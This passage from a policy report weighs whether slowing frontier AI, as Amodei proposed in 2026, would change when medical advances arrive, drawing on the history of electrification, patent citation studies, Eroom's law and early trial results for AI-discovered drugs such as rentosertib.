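One reply is that everyone in a race may prefer a slower one. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed Amodei's essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Each of them would lose by slowing down alone, but they might lose little if everyone did. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei says, which would give it more room to slow down. But these executives risk little by voicing support, and a binding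 agreement would be much better evidence that they prefer a slower race.

A better reply, in practice, is that a government can speed up a technology without its rivals' agreement, for example by paying for vaccines, trial sites or safety research. Fist, Burga and Hwang, in *Preparing for Launch*, argue that AI will not automatically solve the most important problems first, and they want the United States to speed up the beneficial uses. A government can also hold a technology back for decades without meaning to, as Amodei thinks regulators did with nuclear power. Competition makes it very hard to slow the most profitable technology, but governments have much more freedom to speed up or slow down the others.

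### What an extra year or two would change

The 2026 proposals to slow AI down offer a way to test how far policy could change the order. In September, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with China and others. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks, if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend).

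A delay of that length would do little to put medicine or energy ahead of AI. In a field with a steady stream of twelve-year projects, none of which fail, delaying AI by one year would let an extra twelfth of the projects now under way finish before it arrives. A two-year delay would let an extra sixth finish. These projects would have been nearly done anyway. Power plants typically wait more than twice Amodei's longer figure just to join the American grid.

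The delay would also postpone any contributions from more capable AI. In the earlier example, AI cuts a twelve-year project to 7.5 years by doing everything except a seven-year trial ten times faster. If the AI arrives two years after the project starts, researchers do two years of the work at the old speed and the AI does the remaining three in 0.3 years, so the project takes 9.3 years including the trial. Patients would therefore wait 1.8 years longer than if the AI had been available from the start. A project already in its trial would lose no time, because the AI doesn't speed up the trial.

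Amodei still says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If those cures depend on more capable AI, a two-year delay would take up two of the five years in his shorter estimate. But current AI could keep helping in the meantime. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's models could drive years of innovation even if work on better ones stopped.

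A year or two is a long time in software. It could be enough for companies to test a new way of monitoring AI agents, for legislators to pass a law, or for the forecasting tools Forethought hopes for to spread. Amodei mainly wants safety research to get ahead of AI's capabilities, and he might be able to change the order of those two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two is enough even for this. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore require an agreement with China.

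Amodei's proposals would also delay AI by less than he wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his proposals is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before developers may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but even five months is less than half of the shorter delay Amodei had in mind.

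Delay could also make the eventual change more sudden. If computing power at the largest site kept doubling every seven months while AI research made no progress for two years, it would grow roughly elevenfold, and the next major advance could immediately run on far more computers. A slowdown that also limited new chips would avoid this, but it would be harder to agree on.

Still, the waiting period is a good example of differential technological development, because it restricts only one use of AI. For two or three months, a company could not use its new model to design the next one, but biologists could use it immediately. A longer waiting period could slow AI research while still letting medicine benefit from each new model, whereas a pause in training would deny new models to both.

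## When one advance has sped up others: the historical evidence

Giving biologists early access to a new AI model helps patients only if progress in AI carries over to medicine. Economists can find some evidence on whether it will by checking which other fields gained from past enabling advances and how long the gains took.

Economists call an advance a general purpose technology if many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it lets its users invent new things. Steam engines, electricity and microelectronics are the usual examples. The need for further invention explains much of the delay before other industries benefit. A hospital can't benefit from a better chip until somebody designs a scanner that uses it, and chip makers earn more from better chips when such products exist. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) shows how this dependence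 can slow innovation in both industries. If their only dealings are buying and selling, each ignores part of the benefit that its inventions bring to the other, so both innovate "too little, too late". Progress also slows when either industry is bad at predicting what the other will develop.

Growth may even dip at first. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general purpose technology leads people to invest in the other inputs it needs. Output and productivity grow slowly or shrink until enough of these inputs exist, and then growth speeds up.

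### The electric motor

Electric light bulbs appeared in 1879, and power stations opened in New York and London by 1881. Yet electricity supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories around 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). Its share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, builders stacked the factory on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains in its summary of David's work that they gained almost nothing from this change.

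The big gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and finds that electric drive saved energy, but that the greater output factories got from the same equipment and labour mattered more. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, credit the new factories with markedly faster growth in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War, nearly 40 years after the first power stations.

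David blamed the delay mostly on old factories that still worked. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that replacing them was unprofitable. A rough calculation shows this could explain the timing. If factories lasted 40 years and owners switched to electricity only when they rebuilt, one in 40 factories would switch each year, and the electrified share would take 18 years to rise from 5 percent to 50.

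Computers were also slow to raise productivity. When David was writing in 1990, the microprocessor was about as old as the light bulb had been in 1900, and economists were wondering why computers had helped so little. Jovanovic and Rousseau later found in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) that productivity growth slowed more in the computer era than in the electrical one.

These cases are good evidence that a technology takes decades to spread when it requires new buildings and equipment, as most energy technologies do. They are weaker evidence about how soon the first products appear, because one company can build a modern factory long before most of its competitors do. They also concern production, whereas people who put AI first mainly expect it to speed up research.

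### Do inventions in one field lead to inventions in another?

Patents allow a more direct test, because each one cites the earlier patents it builds on. In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr analysed 1.8 million American patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to measure how much each field drew on every other field and how many years the influence took. They then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004, using these measurements and the number of patents in the "upstream" fields it drew on. In their main tests they left out citations within a field, because a field can keep growing for reasons unrelated to its past inventions, such as rising government funding.

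In one of their examples, coatings had a similar patenting rate to nuclear and x-ray technology from 1975 to 1984. Nuclear and x-ray patents drew heavily on electrical measurement, while coatings drew on a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies that grew much faster over the next decade. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and x-ray technology.

Across 36 broad fields, upstream patenting explained 55 percent of the variation in how much each field patented, partly because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field, the figure fell to 14 percent. With the same controls, a 10 percent rise in the patenting they predicted for a field went with a rise of about 8.5 percent in its actual patenting. Among 353 narrower fields, the rise was only 3 to 4 percent.

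They also checked whether rising demand could be making related fields grow together. If it were, growth in the fields that use a technology should predict its patenting just as well as growth in the fields it draws on. They found that growth in the fields it draws on was the stronger predictor.

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, set themselves a harder task, which was to predict how fast patenting would grow in each of about 650 fields. Growth rates jump around much more than totals. They used American patents from 1836 to 2017 and a model that, in the long run, reduces to:

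growth of a field = contribution of its own research effort + β × average growth of the fields it draws on

The average includes the field itself and gives more weight to the fields it cites more often. β (beta) measures how strongly past knowledge feeds new knowledge. In their illustration, β is 0.5 and two fields each take half their knowledge from the other. Research effort grows by 2 percent a year in the first field and 5 percent in the second, and their knowledge grows by 2.75 and 4.25 percent. If effort in the first field grows by 4 percent instead, its knowledge grows by 4.25 percent a year. Knowledge growth in the second field also rises, to 4.75 percent, even though effort there still grows by 5 percent.

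Pichler and colleagues estimated β from the real data at between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on whether they measured growth over one year or ten. Those values are close to 1, above which growth would explode, but they may be weaker evidence than they seem that a burst of progress in AI would spread everywhere. β includes the effect of a field's own past work, and Acemoglu and colleagues found that most citations stay within a field, so much of the feedback may never reach other fields.

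The model forecast patent counts well when Pichler and colleagues fitted it to data up to 2002 and tested it on 2003 to 2017. They compared its forecasts with ones based only on each field's own history. When they gave the model the neighbouring fields' actual growth, its average error was smaller by 28 percent of a field's patent count. Without that information, its error was still smaller by 20 percent of the count. Using the neighbours' actual growth improved forecasts one year ahead by only about 3 percent, but the improvement peaked at 63 percent seven years ahead. Progress in one field seems to take years to show up in neighbouring fields.

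An advance also mainly helps closely linked fields. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a field gains mostly from the ten fields it draws on most, and hardly at all from those beyond the top twenty. In their network of fields, drugs lie at the edge, with close links to organic chemistry, while electrical devices are near the centre. An advance in software might therefore have to improve chemistry or laboratory equipment before it led to new drugs, with a delay at each step. Medicine as a whole is less isolated. Pichler and colleagues found that the patent class covering diagnosis and surgery affected other fields more than any other class did.

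Neither study provides much evidence about a breakthrough as large as AI that does most research. Pichler and colleagues kept their list of fields fixed, so they could not capture the arrival of a new technology, and Acemoglu and colleagues left open whether "large leaps" spread in the same way as ordinary inventions. Their results also depend on including at least some computer and communication fields, so the computer boom of the 1990s may account for much of the pattern. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) still considered it uncertain how a shock in one sector affects innovation in others. A field can also patent more every year without giving its customers better products.

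### Cheaper tools, more expensive drugs

The drug industry is the strongest counterexample to the idea that better research tools bring faster results. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists several ways the industry's tools improved. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. By the end of the 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein then fell tenfold. Computing power became far cheaper over the same decades.

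The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Scannell, who has worked as a drug industry analyst, and his colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law" in 2012. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

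Eroom's law describes the cost of developing drugs, not the number approved each year. Regulators approved about 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, so companies maintained that rate by spending far more. This steady output makes the hundredfold decline in drugs per dollar less alarming, but it also means that enormous improvements in tools and increases in spending together did little to speed up the arrival of new drugs.

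Scannell's main explanation is that the tools made testing molecules cheaper without making the tests better at predicting results in patients. Before a trial, researchers test a drug on cells, animals or a computer model of the disease. Scannell and Bosley define a test's "predictive validity" as how closely its ranking of possible drugs would match their ranking in patients, and measure it as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks every drug correctly, and 0 means it is no better than choosing at random.

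They modelled drug discovery as a search for rare successes and found that raising the correlation by just 0.1 could matter as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules. The reason is easiest to see from a formula that follows from their assumptions:

expected result in patients = correlation × result in the test

Test scores and results in patients are both measured in standard deviations above the average molecule. A molecule that only just makes the top one in 10,000 scores about 3.7 in the test. If the correlation between the two measures is 0.4, its expected result in patients is about 1.5. Testing a hundred times as many molecules and choosing one that only just makes the top one in a million raises the test score to about 4.8 and the expected result to 1.9. Raising the correlation to 0.5 improves the expected result by almost as much without testing more molecules. If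 the correlation is close to 0, testing more molecules barely improves the expected result.

This explains why cheap screening achieves little when tests predict poorly, but not why drug research got worse. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the tests companies used became less predictive on average, because companies had less use for good tests once those tests had led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers found excellent drugs. Once the patents expired, those drugs became cheap, and companies had little reason to look for better ones. They moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the available tests predict poorly. Scannell and Bosley present this as a hypothesis. Their model shows that a small decline in predictive validity could have cancelled out large improvements in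 tools, but it doesn't show that this happened.

Others put more weight on the cost of trials. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by an investor in young biotechnology companies, calls the rising cost of clinical development the main cause. The two explanations overlap because around 90 percent of projects fail in human trials, so a company pays for about ten attempts to get one drug. If better tests doubled the success rate, trial costs per successful drug would halve even if each trial cost the same.

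The long decline stopped around 2010. Approvals have since roughly doubled, but many of the new drugs treat rare diseases, so each helps fewer patients. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since then. But Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. It estimates companies' return on research at 7.0 percent in 2025, but only 2.9 percent without GLP-1 drugs, which include the new weight-loss medicines.

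Scannell credits genetics with part of the improvement, which gives optimists some support. For diseases with a simple genetic cause, researchers can now find the patients who share it and build tests that predict their response fairly well. The Century of Biology reports that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetics supports their mechanism. Cheap sequencing helped where it improved researchers' choice of what to try. It helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less.

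### When an advance carries over

These cases suggest four conditions under which an enabling advance leads quickly to results in another field.

| Condition | Electric motors in factories | Cheap screening of drugs |
|---|---|---|
| It acts on the limiting step | Only once unit drive removed the shafts | No, if poor tests were the bottleneck |
| Users can reorganise around it | Yes, but mostly when they rebuilt | Yes, but around poor tests |
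| Complementary tools exist | Yes, after decades of investment | Not for diseases without good tests |
| Users can check results cheaply | Yes, from a factory's output | No, only through trials |

Reorganising is not enough by itself. In the 1980s and 1990s, the drug industry rebuilt its research around the new tools, moving from observing how drugs affected living tissue to searching for molecules that bound tightly to a single protein. The new method was quicker and easier to scale up, but Scannell told Lubroth that productivity fell spectacularly during this period. In terms of Jones's model, the machines had become very good at tasks that were not holding research back.

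Companies could repeat this mistake with AI. Scannell warns that an AI trained on the results of unrealistic tests would only raise "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He suspects that many young companies that say they are built around AI are adding it to old methods, much as factories once fitted electric motors to layouts designed for steam. He expects AI to have a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity, though he is enthusiastic about companies that start with a realistic test and then use AI to get more out of it. Scannell now runs a biotechnology company, so he has a stake in how its rivals are judged.

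The best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did is that it can help invent what it needs. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI might plan a new laboratory, write its software, or compare decades of old animal tests with the trials that followed to find which tests predicted well. AI could also work for both the makers and the users of a technology, which might ease the problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

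Two obstacles would remain. Scannell says that computer models in biology often need better data more than better algorithms, and that collecting new data is slow. Companies also have little incentive to pay for better tests, because once an early trial shows that a drug works, competitors can copy its mechanism without having paid for the test that led to it. More intelligence would not give companies that incentive, although a government could fund the tests itself.

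The clearest sign that AI differs from earlier tools would be a higher success rate in patients. If 100 drugs chosen with AI completed their trials, about 10 would succeed at the usual rate, and chance would rarely produce more than 16. Twenty successes would be strong evidence that AI had improved the choice of drugs. If AI instead produced ten times as many candidates with the same failure rate, it would resemble earlier cheap screening. Researchers would have to compare drugs for similar diseases, because a company that worked only on rare genetic disorders would probably beat the average without AI.

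## Evidence from biotechnology: discovery, laboratories and trials

Enough AI-discovered drugs have now completed early trials for a first comparison with other drugs. They seem to pass safety tests more often but to help patients at about the same rate. Nobody has shown that they get through trials faster, and trials take up most of the time between choosing a target and selling a drug.

### From target to approval

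A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes what the target does, improve it, and pick one version as the preclinical candidate. Researchers test the candidate in animals before giving it to people. Phase 1 trials mostly check whether it is safe. Phase 2 trials are the first real test of whether it helps patients, and phase 3 trials try to confirm the benefit in a larger group. The company can then apply for approval.

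Rentosertib shows where AI has saved time so far. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine is developing the drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills about half of untreated patients within two to three years. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe how one AI system ranked possible targets using data on patients' tissue, research papers and grant applications, and put a protein called TNIK first. Another AI system generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones, found that the liver would probably clear them too quickly, and improved them. Going from target to drug candidate took roughly 18 months.

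*AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico researchers, puts the industry average for this work at 2.5 to 4 years and the company's average at 13 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives a typical time of three to five years. Rentosertib therefore reached this point between one and three and a half years sooner than usual. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the figures for Insilico's projects because the company supplied them. Insilico could also build on earlier research by other scientists, who had linked TNIK to several processes that drive fibrosis and had published its structure and two molecules that block it.

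| Stage | Usual time | Usual success rate | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5 to 5 years | No comparable figure | 13 to 18 months at Insilico |
| Target to first human trial | 3 to 6 years | No comparable figure | Shorter |
| Phase 1 | 6 to 7 years together with phase 2 | 40 to 65% | More successes, no known time saving |
| Phase 2 | See phase 1 | About 40% | None visible |
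| Phase 3 and approval | 3 to 4 years | About half pass phase 3 | Too few cases |
| Phase 1 to approval | 10 years | About 8% | None visible |

The last row comes from two sources. IQVIA, which runs clinical trials for drug companies and sells health data, gives a median of 10 years for drugs in 2025 in *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Rentosertib's lead investigator expects phase 3 and approval to take three to four years "under favorable conditions", which would leave six or seven of the ten for the earlier phases. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a shorter median of 8.3 years and reports that 7.9 percent of drugs entering phase 1 eventually win approval. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites worse figures for cancer drugs, with an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a less than 5 percent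 chance of getting through them all.

Trials have not become steadily faster as AI has improved. The time from phase 1 to approval fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Some of this rise came from a change in the kinds of trials companies ran. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials were recruiting patients faster than before but made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting. It also found that the gaps between successive trials had grown by three months.

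The table leaves out the research that identifies a target. Epoch AI cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new target and the first trials of a drug against it. AI might save far more time at this stage than in designing molecules, though nobody has measured how much.

### How soon a drug begun today could be approved

If a company picks a target in January 2027, takes five years to reach the first trial and needs another ten to win approval, the drug would arrive in January 2042. The duration formula from earlier in this report shortens only the compressible time, so the date it gives depends heavily on how much of the fifteen years is fixed.

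| What AI speeds up | Total time | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 years | January 2042 |
| Work before the first trial, 10 times | 10.5 years | Mid-2037 |
| Work before the first trial, instantly | 10 years | January 2037 |
| Everything except 2 years of treatment and follow-up, 2 times | 8.5 years | Mid-2035 |
| Everything except 2 years of treatment and follow-up, 10 times | 3.3 years | Spring 2030 |

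If trials keep their present length, even instant discovery gives a project speed-up of only 1.5. But patients take the drug for only a small part of the ten years that trials last. Rentosertib's phase 2a trial (an early, small phase 2 trial) treated each patient for 12 weeks, and its phase 3 trial will treat each for 52. With several more months for phase 1 and follow-up, the total is about two years. Companies spend the rest of the time recruiting patients, planning and paying for the next trial, analysing results and waiting for regulators. The first phase 3 patient took the drug 15 months after the phase 2a results came out in June 2025, a gap longer than the treatment in both trials combined.

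Much of the disagreement between Amodei and his critics is therefore about those other eight years. No drug begun in 2027 will arrive before about 2037 if they can't be shortened, but some could arrive in 2030 if the work done in those years can go ten times faster. Besides clever AI, that would require hospitals, companies and regulators to work far faster than they do now. It would also be possible only for diseases in which a year of treatment is enough to show a benefit.

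Both dates hold only if the drug works, and most don't. With a success rate of 7.9 percent, a company would need about 28 candidates to have a 90 percent chance of at least one approval. AI could supply the candidates, and testing them in parallel would take no longer than testing one, but every trial would need its own patients. Twenty-eight drugs for the same disease might also all fail if they rest on the same mistaken idea about its cause.

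For a disease that nobody understands, AI could save much more time. The 28 years of earlier research and ten years of trials add up to 38 years. If AI made the earlier research ten times faster, the total would fall to 12.8 years, making the whole project about three times faster without shortening any trial. A tenfold speed-up is probably generous, since researchers must have spent part of those 28 years on slow experiments or waiting for better instruments.

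### What AlphaFold solved

AlphaFold is the clearest past example of AI solving a major problem in biology. Before it, researchers could spend years working out the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, predicts the stable shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments can measure them, and its leading developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Epoch AI quotes the malaria researcher Matthew Higgins, whose team had struggled for years to work out the details of one protein. When they combined their own model with AlphaFold's prediction, they could see how the whole system worked.

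But a drug designer also needs to know which molecules will bind to the protein, whether blocking it will help the patient, and what else the drug will do in the body. When Epoch AI reviewed these problems in 2025, AI had made progress on all of them but had solved none. AI models barely beat chance on one realistic test of whether small molecules would bind to proteins. Predictions of whether a drug would work or be toxic were better than chance, but only for limited kinds of molecule and with a lot of expert preparation.

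One reason is that researchers had unusually good data on protein shapes. Epoch AI quotes a report in which the US National Academies say that reliable data in the life sciences are scarce and fragmented, except for genetic sequences and structures.

A drug project that began with AlphaFold's help in 2021 would normally reach approval around 2036, so the lack of a surge in new medicines so far is weak evidence against AI's usefulness in drug development.

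### How much faster laboratories could go

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated how much AI could speed up biomedical research. They searched publications up to March 2025 and found 20 reported speed-ups for biomedical research and related work in 16 publications. Most fell into two groups. Ordinary uses of AI and robots made tasks less than three times as fast, while highly automated systems made physical tasks more than ten times as fast and cognitive tasks more than 50 times as fast. From the lower group, Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that current AI could roughly double the speed of research. From the upper group, they chose speed-ups of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical tasks as bounds for a very advanced future AI.

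The upper figures come from narrow tasks. The AI system PaperQA2 took 8 minutes to write the kind of encyclopaedia-style article that human editors said took them 10 to 40 hours. A robotic chemist did 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. But the robot worked around the clock and handled 16 samples at a time, so the gain came mostly from doing more experiments at once, and each experiment wasn't 40 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and that researchers may be more likely to publish impressive results. Even the twofold estimate is extrapolated from separate tasks, some of them in consulting and office writing, and not measured on whole research projects.

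They applied the same duration formula to an invented three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological processes that cannot be shortened. Current AI would cut the total to 19.5 months, and the most advanced AI would cut it to 3.6 months, three of them spent waiting. The result depends heavily on the assumption that only three months are fixed. If all 12 months of laboratory work were fixed, the most advanced AI would cut the project only to about 12.2 months.

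Eight senior biomedical researchers then judged how far the upper bounds would apply to projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the bounds were too high for carrying out experiments and for coming up with hypotheses, as did all seven who answered about designing experiments. One pointed out that taking blood samples from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had needed to measure an effect three months after treatment. But at least half of those who answered found large gains plausible in preparing manuscripts and getting ethics approval. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately. Eight people are too few to represent biology, but they had firsthand knowledge of how long the work in their projects took.

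Very little of the delay from paperwork is time spent working, which helps explain their answers about it, though these may look surprising because no AI can make a committee meet sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Doing the reading instantly would save almost no time, but a journal that accepted AI reviews could remove most of the 17 weeks.

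Laboratories can remove some of their own delays in the same way. A start-up called Capable says it can go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that it did this by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. He takes this as evidence that AI isn't what makes research faster, but it is equally good evidence that many delays in biology last only until somebody pays to remove them. AI also makes that spending more worthwhile, because a laboratory that designs a new drug every day loses more by waiting months to test it.

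Living cells limit the speed of research more strictly. Human cells divide about once a day, and putting a piece of DNA into a living cell can take up to a week. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies to Amodei that such slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, but he thinks some could be sped up. For example, *E. coli*, the bacterium often used to copy DNA, divides every 20 minutes, while a species from a salt marsh divides every 9.4 minutes. Cheaper DNA would also help. Its price fell from about $20 to $0.10 a letter between 2000 and 2020 but has not fallen since.

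### Two disputed cases from 2026

In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted biology experiments in a physical laboratory, some with help from AI. The help made no significant difference to the main outcome. This is the most direct evidence so far that good written advice doesn't turn a beginner into a competent experimenter. But a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, and it used AI models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. It also provides little evidence about experts, who can already handle the equipment and may gain more from advice on what to try.

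Some laboratory problems are hard to describe to an AI. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose team took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its experiments. An AI that only read the team's notes could not have seen the oily film in the dish, though one with cameras and robot hands might have.

The second case is about who made a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. A group in Copenhagen then said it had already been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. If the group is right, measuring the speed of the discovery from the day Claude started work leaves out four years of other people's research. Claude may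 still have added something important, but the announcement of a discovery can't show how much. That would require comparing what the group knew before and after Claude's work.

### Do AI-discovered drugs work better?

Rentosertib has produced the most detailed results in patients. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in the 17 on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0* gives about 80 millilitres as the smallest change that matters to patients.

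The result is promising but far from conclusive. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but the published ranges of uncertainty don't seem to support this. They imply a difference between the two groups of about 119 millilitres, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −10 to +250, so chance could explain it. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose completed the treatment. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking an existing drug for the disease. All the patients lived in China. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

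The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. It will include 320 patients, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), and the first took the drug in September 2026. The lead investigator, quoted there, estimates three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval, which would mean late 2029 or 2030. That would narrowly meet this report's lowest biotechnology milestone, an approved drug designed with AI, by 2030, which Epoch AI thought unlikely. It would still fit Epoch AI's argument that any drug approved by 2030 was already in development in 2025.

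One drug's result is weak evidence of AI's general success rate. The most cited figures come from *Redefining drug discovery*, a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1 trials by the end of 2023 succeeded, or 88 percent, compared with the usual 40 to 65 percent. With so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 96 percent, but even 70 percent would be unusually good. In phase 2, the success rate was about 40 percent, the same as for other drugs.

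*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether the target matters in the disease, and AI hasn't yet shown that it chooses targets better than people do. Another possible explanation is that AI companies have picked easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes use well-understood biology and chemistry, which makes safety problems less likely.

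Newer data partly address this objection. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the others, while phase 2 success was about equal. Too few had finished phase 3 to compare. The IQVIA Institute checked that each programme had used AI, but the sample is small, and most programmes designed molecules for known targets. Companies of the same type and size may also have chosen targets of different difficulty.

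If AI raised phase 1 success from 50 to 75 percent and changed nothing else, companies would get 50 percent more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. They would also need to run 50 percent more phase 2 trials, and no drug would be approved sooner. According to ProMarket, BCG itself called the overall effect positive but modest.

Several early AI drugs have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* says that Exscientia stopped a cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested it would not work well enough, and that Recursion reported limited effects from one of its drugs. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says DSP-1181's developers abandoned it after phase 1, although it appeared safe. IntuitionLabs' *AI Discovered Drugs Clinical Trials 2026* reports that Schrödinger halted another drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment. Such failures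 are normal in drug development, so they are evidence only against claims that AI has made failure rare.

It is also unclear which approval would count as the first for an AI-discovered drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't record whether companies used AI to discover the drugs it approves. A company that used a computer model for one step could claim to be first, while a stricter definition, which rentosertib would meet, might require AI to have found both the target and the molecule.

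### Who could shorten trials?

Different people control different parts of the delay, and AI developers control very few of them.

| Change | What it would save | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate outcomes | Part of the follow-up | Researchers who validate them, regulators who accept them |
| Better human-tissue models | Trials of drugs that would fail | Laboratories and their funders |
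| Faster recruitment | Perhaps three years | Hospitals, drug companies and patients |
| Shorter gaps between trials | Months or years | Drug companies and investors |
| Changed rules | Review time, some repeated trials | Regulators and legislators |

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. Breathing tests, for example, can show within months whether a drug for lung fibrosis seems to work, while finding out whether it extends life would take years. A drug may, however, improve the measurement without helping the patient. AI could search past trials for measurements that predicted patients' outcomes well, but only if companies share the data.

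Better models of human tissue, such as small pieces of lung grown from patients' cells, would help companies avoid trials that are going to fail, although they would not make any trial shorter. The earlier evidence on Eroom's law suggests that avoiding those failures would matter more than another increase in the number of molecules.

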